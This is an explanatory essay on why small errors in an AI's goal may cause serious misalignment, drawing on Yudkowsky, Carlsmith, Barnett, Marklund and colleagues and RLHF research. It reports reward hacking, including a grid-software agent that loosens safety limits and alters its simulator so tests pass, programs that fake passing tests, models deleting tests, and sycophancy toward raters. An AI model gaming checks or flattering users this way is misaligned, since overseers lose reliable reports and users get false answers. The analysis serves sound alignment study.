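# Why a small error in an AI's goal might cause serious misalignment

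## What the claim says

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. One of its oldest arguments is about goals that are almost right. Human aims are hard to state in full, so a machine's goal will probably be slightly wrong. If the machine pursues that goal with great skill, the results might be worthless or terrible by the standard of what people meant.

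The same pattern occurs in ordinary work. Suppose a call centre manager tells staff to keep calls short. Up to a point this works as intended, and operators stop chatting and customers get through sooner. But an operator who cared only about short calls would hang up on everyone who rang. The average call would last a second, and no customer would get help.

### The terms

The *intended goal* is what the manager really wants: customers helped without wasted time. The instruction is a *specification*, meaning anything that conveys the goal to whoever must pursue it. For AI systems, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists instructions, reward functions, examples, constraints and performance measures. Companies also write long documents about how their systems should behave, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, calls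 publishing them an emerging best practice. The *proxy* is the goal that the AI is given or learns in place of the intended one. In the call centre, this is a low average call length.

Developers build modern AI systems by *training* them, usually without typing in a goal. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a large mathematical model so that the model's output scores better on some measure. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, explains that the model first learns to imitate patterns in a very large amount of data, and developers then use feedback to push it towards more helpful answers. Much of that feedback is *reward*, a number that rates the model's behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes rewards based on human preferences, on the judgments of other AI models and, for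 mathematics and code, on programs that check the result. When the reward is based on human preferences, developers commonly train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which of two outcomes a person would choose, and use it to do the scoring.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a designer whose preferences over outcomes are too complicated to write down exactly, so the agent maximizes an approximation, or proxy. The intended goal is a utility function, U, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is, and the proxy is Û. *Optimization* is the search for the outcome with the highest number, and *optimization pressure* is how hard and how widely a system searches.

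A toy version of the call centre shows why the width of the search matters. Suppose an operator knows two ways of working. A chatty call takes twelve minutes and is worth 8 to the manager (that is U), while a brisk call takes six minutes and is worth 10. The brisk call wins on length and it also wins on value, so the manager loses nothing by using the proxy. Now the operator thinks of a third option, hanging up at once, which is worth 0. Nobody has touched the proxy, yet the best option by the proxy is now the worst one on the list. The manager's loss is the *regret*:

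regret = U(x\*) − U(x̂)

Here x\* is the best available option by the intended goal and x̂ is the best by the proxy. The regret was 0 with two options and is 10 with three. (Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people make it a target, is the usual name for this sort of thing.)

*Misalignment* is any difference between the goal an AI pursues and the intended goal, regardless of how much harm it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, describes two ways it can arise. In the first, people give the AI a goal that is an imperfect proxy for what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts a case in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head. Researchers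 call this *reward hacking*, where an agent scores well through a shortcut that doesn't achieve the intended goal. The second is *goal misgeneralization*, where the AI learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one in new situations. The standard example is an agent that learned to fetch a coin that was always in the same place in a video game, and kept going to that place after researchers moved the coin.

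None of this requires a malfunction. The bucket-wearing agent did very well at the task as its reward defined it.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute points out that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading AI systems have, so alignment research in practice mostly studies behaviour. What people "intend" is also ambiguous. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Gabriel's distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and an AI could match one of these while missing another.

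### The argument in four premises

With those terms the argument is short.

1. The intended goal is complex.
2. Training conveys it with some error.
3. Strong optimization of a slightly wrong goal gives very bad results by the right one.
4. A capable AI will optimize strongly, and people will not correct it in time.

The first two premises lead only to a slightly wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the second premise, stating that the mathematical objectives developers use in training often capture only part of what they intend. Its example is a model that learns to predict the next word in a text, when the developers want a product that gives people accurate and useful information. A slightly wrong goal is not alarming in itself. Most firms survive even though every employee works from an imperfect account of what the employer wants.

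The third premise, usually called *value fragility*, is the step in the argument from an imperfect goal to a disastrous outcome. It does not depend on how anyone builds an AI. It concerns how good the best reachable world by the standard of one goal would be by the standard of another that differs slightly.

The fourth premise makes two claims, and either could be false on its own. Perhaps a capable AI need not optimize so strongly. Researchers have proposed designs for *mild optimization*, which deliberately stop short of the highest-scoring option. Or perhaps the AI does optimize strongly but lets people correct it or shut it down, which researchers call *corrigibility*. People could then repair a flawed goal after its first bad results. This is roughly what has happened so far. Marklund and colleagues, who are worried about the long run, grant that most reward hacking in the literature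 is benign and that designers can typically fix it by changing the objective. Experts disagree about whether this would continue with much more capable systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some consider human extinction a plausible outcome of losing control of AI, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

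Thorstad quotes a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that combines the premises. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials. Curing cancer is a fine goal, but the request leaves out the condition that nobody be harmed, which no one would think to add when asking a doctor. Thorstad objects that a system this capable would hardly understand its instructions so crudely. This mainly challenges the second premise, about the size and kind of error to expect. It doesn't affect the third, because a system that did pursue speed above everything would do just as much harm.

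### Four conclusions of different strength

People who argue about whether a small error in an AI's goal could cause misalignment often have different conclusions in mind. The weakest is that any mismatch between the AI's goal and the intended one is misalignment, which is trivially true by definition. Thorstad imagines a system that places only slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea. It is misaligned, but not in a way that matters much. CSIS gives an equally mild example, a model that tells someone to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic.

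The dispute is over the stronger conclusions. One is that *some* small mismatches are catastrophic, meaning that strong optimization would make them leave people far worse off than if nobody had switched the system on. The Singapore AI Safety Institute comes close to this claim when it warns that subtle mis-specifications can give unacceptable results if a system optimizes rigidly for the literal specification. But the claim that some errors are catastrophic is not enough to support a forecast. Thorstad asks for a reason to think that real errors would be catastrophic, and describes two forms that such an error might take. An AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. Evidence that training leaves some kind of error is not enough to show that it leaves either of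 these.

A stronger claim is that *most* small mismatches are catastrophic, not just some. If only a few kinds of error are catastrophic, designers can look for those and guard against them, and ordinary sloppiness elsewhere will do no great damage. But if most are, getting close to the right goal helps very little. Marklund and colleagues prove a result this strong under stated conditions, for sufficiently capable agents and for fixed goals that depend only on outcomes. Outside a formal model, though, "most" is ambiguous unless we specify which errors to count. Most random changes to a computer program break it, but a competent programmer's mistakes are not random, and many are harmless. The errors that matter here are those that training tends to produce, which may be a small and unusual subset of all possible errors.

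The last conclusion, that *all* small mismatches are catastrophic and only an exact match is safe, is too strong. *Value fragility and AI takeover*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), gives a contrived but sufficient counterexample. Someone whose goal is "make at least one paperclip" would be entirely content with a world optimized for the goal "maximize paperclips". The green tea drinkers are probably another counterexample.

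### Yudkowsky's essay

Worry about the purposes of machines is older than any of this. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The idea that a near miss could cost nearly everything owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed there that unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes the future, that future "will contain almost nothing of worth". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.)

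Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom, the human dislike of repetition, might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that did not value conscious experience might go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible. A third mind keeps pleasant feelings but does not require them to be about anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped no one. A companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

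These examples also show that "slightly wrong" is ambiguous. A goal that omits consciousness differs from the full list by only one entry, but the worlds that rank highest under the two goals might be completely different.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent AI would not come to see its goal as a mistake. An agent that wants only paperclips picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips, and nothing in that calculation would make it want something else. He also argues that a mind can succeed without boredom. An efficient agent needs to try new things only until it finds a good option, which it can then repeat forever. On this view, wanting continual novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution.

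In the comments beneath the essay, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed. He asked whether, if Yudkowsky was right, the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values at all. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky only because people judge it by the values it gave them. Another commenter compared human values to the 8,000 parts of the scoring function in the chess computer Deep Blue, and argued that if the parts were lost but the aim of winning remained, someone could rebuild whatever was useful. The reply was that people care about the parts themselves, so new parts that only helped to win would not replace them. A further commenter, who seems closest to right, agreed that relentless pursuit of an imprecise goal would probably make for a dull universe, but thought this possible only if a single agent gained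 and kept an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. This objection concerns the fourth premise, which the essay does little to argue for.

The essay states the view and illustrates it. Yudkowsky says that the full defence rests on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts and that he is giving only the conclusion. He claims that more than one possible loss would destroy all value, not that every loss would, which is the "some" version. Elsewhere he goes further. Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* quotes him as saying that if one starts to mutate an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value that the resulting AI creates "falls off rapidly", which sounds like the "most" version. Carlsmith also repeats Katja Grace's point that the examples in the 2009 essay are rather specific sorts of "slightly different", and thinks that readers easily come away with the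 "all" version although no airtight argument for it exists. Taken without limits, the reasoning would also lead people to expect no value from a future shaped by anyone else's values, since no two people have identical values. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept the repetitive or simulated bliss that Yudkowsky regards as worthless. Carlsmith nonetheless thinks that a great many humans with enormous power would create something far better than a world of paperclips.

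### Carlsmith's definition

*Value fragility and AI takeover* states the claim more neatly. Carlsmith uses "value fragility" to mean that a small difference between two value systems usually leads to importantly different outcomes when something optimizes for each of them to an extreme degree. If two agents, A and B, have slightly different values, a future optimized very intensely for A's values will by default be quite low in value according to B's.

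The values in that first statement are the ones each agent would endorse after careful reflection. Carlsmith distinguishes the statement from a second claim, that two agents who start with slightly different desires and convictions would still differ at least somewhat after both had reflected. He calls this extremely non-convergent reflection. Either claim can be true without the other. Reflection might lead agents from a wide range of starting points to the same values, even if any agents whose considered values did differ slightly would build worlds that the others found worthless. Or reflection might leave agents with slightly different values, but each would be happy enough in the other's best world. Only the two claims together imply that agents who start out slightly different should expect to dislike each other's ideal futures.

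If reflection did make values converge, an AI that began with a small error in its values might correct it by reflecting, and fragility would then not matter. But this assumes that the AI reflects and then acts on what it concludes. An AI that fills the world with paperclips does the damage even if it would have preferred something else on reflection. Carlsmith therefore also gives a version of the claim without reflection, which compares two value systems whether or not their owners would endorse them on further thought.

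Carlsmith finds it unclear whether Yudkowsky's original claim needs the word "extreme". It hardly seems necessary with paperclips, since even a moderate effort to make them produces little that people value, but paperclips are too far from human values to count as a slight error. A more realistic case is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly wrong idea of each. Carlsmith suspects that some extremity is needed before its conduct differs greatly from that of an AI with the right ideas. He considers it an open question how much is needed, and for which differences in values.

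## How complex the intended goal is

The argument's first premise is that the intended goal is complex, meaning that people would have to convey a lot of information before an AI could tell the outcomes they want from the ones they don't. This information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A goal's complexity in this sense has little to do with how hard it is to achieve. Factoring a 2,000-digit number is extremely hard, but one line is enough to ask for it. A good birthday party for a six-year-old is easy to arrange, but writing down everything that would make it good or bad might take a book.

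The usual source for the premise is Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Its example is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that brings about any outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is inside a burning building, so the user asks for her to be further from its centre. Throwing her out of the building would satisfy the request. The user could add that she must survive, but she might survive with horrible burns. Yudkowsky argues that some finite message would describe every judgment the user would make about such cases, but that it wouldn't necessarily be short.

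"Maximize happiness" is only two words long, but it is an incomplete description of what people want. A machine could satisfy it by putting everyone on a permanent drip of some pleasant drug or, if the designers banned drugs, by putting electrodes in everyone's brain. People who object to both evidently want something besides happiness. The phrase also doesn't specify what happiness is. English speakers understand the word because they have spent years learning what it covers, and a machine without that knowledge would need to have it spelled out. The length of the description therefore depends on what the receiver already knows, and this dependence is the source of most of the disagreement about whether the intended goal is complex.

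In 2024 Yudkowsky guessed that the message might be a few tens of thousands of bits long. He thought the exact number was hard to estimate, and said that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would pose about the same problem.

### Incomplete contracts

People often give one another complicated goals in short messages. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function to a contract. Ideally, it would be what economists call a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write because the parties can't imagine every situation and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive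 rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Incomplete contracts mostly work because courts and shared norms fill the gaps. Suppose a worker is paid a fixed sum for each box they carry across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker will walk around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. If the worker broke it, a court would probably find an implied term about breakages, and the worker could also expect to lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

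Adding a rule about vases wouldn't help much. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, a broken vase wouldn't matter, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that loading all such norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They would rather build machines that can consult the surrounding norms, as the worker does. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) give an everyday example in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*. A friend you ask for coffee won't bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup, even though you didn't rule out either. They complain that the major benchmarks measure what an AI can do but not whether it does what people mean.

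The comparison supports the premise, because nobody can write the whole goal down. It also makes the premise less alarming, because a short instruction can convey a long goal to a recipient who can fill in the rest. But the worker in the example knows what other people would think about a broken vase and has reasons to care. A machine would need some equivalent of both that knowledge and those reasons.

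### A lower bound on the information

Marklund and colleagues formalize this premise. In their model, an *outcome* is a full record of how things turn out, which for a coding agent might be the whole sequence of requests, data and logs it will ever observe. The intended goal U scores outcomes from −1 to 1. People set the *proxy reward* Û before the agent learns about the world, and the agent then learns and takes the course of action with the highest expected Û. The theorem concerns how much information about U the proxy must contain for the results to be acceptable, measured by the mutual information I(U; Û). Whatever people send to the AI (ratings, code, written principles) must contain at least that many bits.

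Marklund and colleagues define "acceptable" using two reference values. The first, V₀, is the best value an agent could achieve while knowing nothing about the world or what anyone wants. Their example is a robot with a random, untrained network, which falls over and lies there. Because this robot is useless but harmless, V₀ is roughly the value of the world before any AI. The second, V̄, is the value a very capable agent produces when it maximizes a score unrelated to what people want. They expect V̄ to be close to zero because such an agent would rearrange the world into some arbitrary pattern. The *safety threshold* V† lies between V̄ and V₀, and average performance below it counts as catastrophic.

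Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. V₀ is the value of the grid as people run it today. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes make a serious blackout much more likely. Designers could patch this failure, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

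The last definition is *attainability*, the highest probability with which an agent that knows the world could bring about a given outcome. The expected attainability is the average of this probability over all the ways the world might be. It is usually tiny for an outcome described in full detail.

Theorem 1 then states that if average performance is at least V†, and if certain independence assumptions hold,

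I(U; Û) ≥ (1 / p) × KL(V† ‖ b)

Here p is the highest expected attainability of any outcome, and b is a baseline equal to V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the value that the agent with the unrelated score produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

KL(V† ‖ b) = V† log₂(V† / b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†) / (1 − b))

The KL factor is roughly the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome when few outcomes are safe. The factor 1/p is roughly the number of safe outcomes the proxy has to rank correctly before it gets to one the agent can reach.

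Suppose p is one in a million, V† is 0.5 and b is 0.001. The KL factor is then 0.5 × 8.966 − 0.5 × 0.999, or about 3.98 bits. Multiplying that by a million gives about 4 million bits.

A simplified version of their model shows where these numbers come from. Every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and one in a thousand is safe. The outcomes lie in a million drawers, only one of which will turn out to be open. The agent finds out which and takes the outcome in it that Û ranks highest. The designers must write Û before anyone knows which drawer will be open, so to reach an average of 0.5, Û must rank a safe outcome highest in half the drawers. Identifying a safe outcome takes about 10 bits, or an average of 5 per drawer if only half the drawers need one. This falls by about 1 bit per drawer because the designers can choose which half to get right. They still need about 4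 bits for each of the million drawers, because information about one drawer doesn't help with any other.

Four million bits is half a megabyte, about as much as the plain text of a novel. This hardly seems prohibitive. If people could convey their goal only by choosing between pairs of outcomes, they would need at least 4 million choices, since each choice carries at most one bit. (The theorem gives a minimum, so a proxy with that much information could still be a bad one.)

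The total depends on quantities that nobody has measured. With the threshold still at 0.5, the minimum number of bits is:

| Baseline b | p = one in a thousand | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 740 | 740 thousand | 740 million |
| 0.001 | 4 thousand | 4 million | 4 billion |
| 0.000001 | 9 thousand | 9 million | 9 billion |

Attainability matters far more than the baseline. The theorem concerns only the number of bits needed to single out some safe outcome. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might need a contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes, and that specifying each might take terabytes. That would be impractical, but it is the amount of data needed to describe an outcome completely. Singling out a safe outcome would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare. Perhaps they are, if most possible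 records of the future are noise, but the paper offers no estimate.

### The independence assumption

A more serious doubt concerns Theorem 1's assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns a blackout on Monday would be bad has learned nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Human preferences aren't like that. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The agent can then generalize perfectly within a group, but it still can't generalize between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the highest expected attainability of any *group*.

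Whether this helps depends on whether the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable together. Marklund and colleagues consider a world without randomness in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound doesn't shrink. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 percent, so 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6.

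Neither extreme is realistic. A capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the grid runs normally and nobody gets hurt", because the group contains a vast number of outcomes that differ in detail. But those outcomes wouldn't all have the same value. The real figure depends on how much structure human values have. People seem to use a few principles to cover many unlike cases, and the theorem can't represent that kind of structure. The proof also requires that what people value be independent of what is attainable, which is doubtful because people formed their tastes in the world they live in.

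So the theorem shows that a goal without much structure would need an enormous message if a fully capable agent maximizes a fixed proxy. It does not establish how large the message must be for the goals people actually have. Marklund and colleagues prove separately that an agent of limited capability can do useful work with very little information.

### What language models already know

The bound counts every bit about U that the proxy contains, including bits from text that people wrote for other reasons. Language models learn from a huge amount of such text, which is the basis of the main objection to treating complexity as an obstacle. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what users meant. Designers could therefore ask such a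 model whether an outcome is good and use its answer as a rough "human value function". A commenter summarized the proposal as a very short message, code that calls GPT and asks it what's good, and Barnett accepted the summary. The goal would still be as complex, but people could refer to it without specifying it in full.

Another commenter put this more technically, saying that the relevant measure is the goal's complexity *given* the model's picture of the world, which for a capable model already includes human values. But the commenter added that this picture also includes many other things that training could make the model's goal, and the simplest goal that does well in training might be one of those.

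Some AI models can accurately predict how appropriate Americans, on average, find everyday behaviour. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the behaviour was from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each scenario, and asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average ratings. Its predictions accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any single participant's ratings were. Newer models did nearly as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7 percent of the same participants, and GPT-5 was more accurate than 97.8 percent.

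The comparison was a little unfair to the humans, because the model was told to predict the average rating while each participant gave a personal one. A person whose rating differs from the average hasn't necessarily misjudged the average. Still, the result is impressive for rules that people rarely spell out. Some of the errors are odd. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7, and it was almost as far off about reading in church. Strimling and colleagues also found that different models tend to make the same errors, so averaging several models' answers would not remove them.

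The evidence on moral questions is more mixed. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 model configurations with human answers from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models come closer to the human answers, but at the fitted rate, a model must be about a thousand times larger to halve the distance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that large models tend to exaggerate human preferences. Where people lean towards an option, the models choose it almost every time. Their agreement with people also varies with the language of the question.

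*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model's moral ratings still match people's after small changes of wording. An earlier experiment had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's across 464 scenarios. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these and changed their meaning by altering a few words, or even one letter. People strongly condemned someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" (−2.9) but were mildly positive when this became "to shave him" (0.5). GPT-4o-mini gave −3.9 and −3.8. When the elderly neighbour shut out of a lift became an elderly mosquito, people's ratings again changed, while the model's barely moved. GPT-4o-mini was a small and cheap model even when OpenAI released it, and a stronger one may well handle these changes better. But the experiment is still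 relevant, because an AI that searches widely for high-scoring outcomes will consider many that resemble nothing in its training text. A pointer to human values would therefore need to be accurate on unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.

A model can also reach the same verdict as people in a different way. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that five models judging whistleblowers broadly reproduced selected patterns in people's judgments, but saw the whistleblowers as kinder and less hostile than people did. This difference might not matter until a case depends on the motive.

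These results make it hard to argue that ordinary human judgments are too complex for a machine to learn, though it is unclear how far the knowledge extends beyond ordinary cases. A separate worry is that a model might get better at predicting people's value judgments while its own move further away from them. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models a standard moral psychology questionnaire and found that their answers differ from those of a representative American sample, and that the gap widens as models become more capable.

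### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reply that the argument was never about knowledge. In a comment on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never since 1996 thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He says the information has to get into the system's *preferences*, which is a different and harder task than getting it into the system's beliefs. The 2007 essay concerned only the amount of information. Yudkowsky says nothing in that essay rules out that the work could be as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. He gives other reasons for the further claim that it is difficult to make a machine care.

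Barnett quotes the standard analogy from MIRI's research agenda. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex to lead to reproduction, but this doesn't turn them against contraception. Understanding the process that made you and what it was selecting for gives you no reason to adopt its aim.

Barnett accepts that knowing human values differs from caring about them, and says that the post was about something between the two. An AI might understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent, which would make its knowledge useless to the designers. GPT-4 provided a source of judgments that people could openly consult. Barnett cites earlier MIRI writings that treat specifying a function that gives such judgments as a hard problem in its own right, separate from making an AI maximize it, and argues that MIRI should be somewhat more optimistic now that specifying one looks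 easier.

Bensinger replied that "Dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short message, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another commenter answered that the stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model inside the AI could follow the AI's whole train of thought. This seems a fair answer to the analogy, but it doesn't explain why the AI would act on the model's advice.

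A year later Barnett restated the case in terms of how models behave. Barnett recalled that around 2015, people who worried about AI commonly imagined a system that would follow its goal rigidly, to an extreme nobody wanted. Present language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, so they act on the user's intention as well as understand it. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Barnett asked how capable a model would have to be before the rigid behaviour appeared, and whether it would count against the theory if a model as able as a top human at months-long computer work still followed instructions sensibly and let people shut it off. The prediction is hard to test unless its proponents commit to answers to questions like these.

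Yudkowsky and Soares have not changed their view much. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, grants that human concepts might get mixed into an AI's drives, but describes caring in exactly the right way as a narrow target. That answer relies on value fragility, because the target wouldn't be so narrow if a rough version of human concern were good enough.

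Barnett seems right that complexity alone is a weaker reason for worry than it was in 2007, when no machine could answer such questions. But more than one goal can produce obedient behaviour. A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is for its work to look helpful will act the same way whenever the user can tell the difference. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, one participant argued that no known training method reliably gives a model goals about the state of the world instead of the signals it receives. Another pointed out that developers have made coding models less likely to delete tests to get a passing result, so training evidently has some influence on which of the two goals a model pursues.

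One commenter on Barnett's post asked what could show that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the real issue is whether they would still care under much heavier optimization. Kovarik said it would be reassuring to see a model that users can't trick into dropping its guardrails, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

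## How training leaves errors in what a model learns

A model can know what people value and still finish training with a goal that is slightly wrong. The argument's second premise is that this usually happens. Errors can enter at each stage of training, and some are much easier to remove than others.

### From raters' judgments to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters choose between pairs of the model's replies. Developers usually fit the reward model to these choices by assuming that each choice depends on the difference between the two replies' scores:

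P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If reply A scores 2 points more than reply B, the rater should pick A about 88 percent of the time.

The first errors come from the raters. Random mistakes do little harm, because the formula allows for raters sometimes picking the worse reply, and these mistakes average out over a large sample. Consistent mistakes don't average out. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a case in which people gave feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, where it looked as if it was holding the ball. More raters wouldn't have helped, because they would all have seen the same misleading picture.

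Training for honesty can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the raters hold a false belief about 5 of them. A model that tells raters what they already believe gets 100 good ratings, while one that always tells the truth gets 95. Both rules are probably about equally easy to learn for a network that can already predict what people think, so the raters' 5 mistakes lead training to favour telling them what they believe. This happens to some extent in practice. Ngo and colleagues note that language models trained on human feedback tend to match a user's stated views whether or not those views are true.

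Limited data also causes errors. Raters compare a tiny fraction of the replies a model could write, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest, sometimes badly. According to Ngo and colleagues, language models have frequently found text that a reward model scores very highly but people think is bad. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats this as unavoidable. Its "proxy compression hypothesis" is that everything people want has to be compressed into a much smaller signal, and that a model optimizing the signal will exploit whatever was lost.

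Automatic checks on code and mathematics do not use raters, but they can also miss errors. A program can pass its tests without solving the problem, for instance by recognizing the test inputs and printing the expected answers.

### Why behaviour does not determine a goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what people want from what they do, might avoid the raters' mistakes, but only with extra assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the method can't work without them.

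They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

Imagine someone called Sam, who picks cake over fruit in cafés and television over a run in the evenings. Here are two pairs that fit:

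| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | picks the option with the highest reward | picks the option with the lowest reward |
| Reward in the café | cake 1, fruit 0 | cake −1, fruit 0 |
| Reward in the evening | television 1, run 0 | television −1, run 0 |
| Behaviour | cake, television | cake, television |

A helper who believed the first pair would bring Sam cake, and a helper who believed the second would hide it. Watching Sam for longer wouldn't settle which pair is correct, because both can predict the same further choices. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since we can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

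Some ambiguity of this sort is harmless. Doubling every reward changes neither Sam's behaviour nor Sam's ranking of the options, so it wouldn't mislead anyone acting for Sam. Other ambiguities disappear once an observer has seen a rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward remains, and it can do harm. Whatever the helper does, some reward function compatible with everything Sam has done would give the helper at least half of the worst possible regret.

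The natural response is that the second pair is silly and a sensible observer would prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. The second pair is just the first with a minus sign in front of each half, so its program is hardly any longer. A third pair, in which Sam wants nothing at all and simply behaves this way, is probably *shorter* than any realistic account, since a realistic account has to describe Sam's actual biases. (This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one.)

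Milder versions of the puzzle are common, even though nobody would conclude that Sam hates cake. Sam might love cake, or might badly want to lose weight but have little willpower. People decide such cases using shared assumptions about what humans are like, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. An observer can't derive these from behaviour alone. The reward-model formula contains one, that raters err only at random. Under that assumption, when the claw fools raters, their ratings count as a real preference for seeing claws in front of balls.

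The result is probably less of an obstacle to learning human goals than it seemed in 2017. Language models learn from text in which people complain about their own weaknesses and argue about each other's, so they can learn the normative assumptions from that text. Writing is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies, and interpreting the text still requires an assumption. But that assumption is something like "people mostly mean what they write", which is fairly mild.

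The problem is more troubling in reverse, because developers also have to work out a trained model's goal from its behaviour alone. Their knowledge of human nature helps them rule out odd explanations of what Sam does, but it may not reliably rule out odd explanations of what a neural network does.

### Low training error without low regret

An agent trained on a reward model's scores might do badly even if the raters are reliable and the scores are very close to the right ones on average. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, meaning that the agent does almost as well as it could. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic sets of data for which an agent that optimizes the learned reward could still do very badly.

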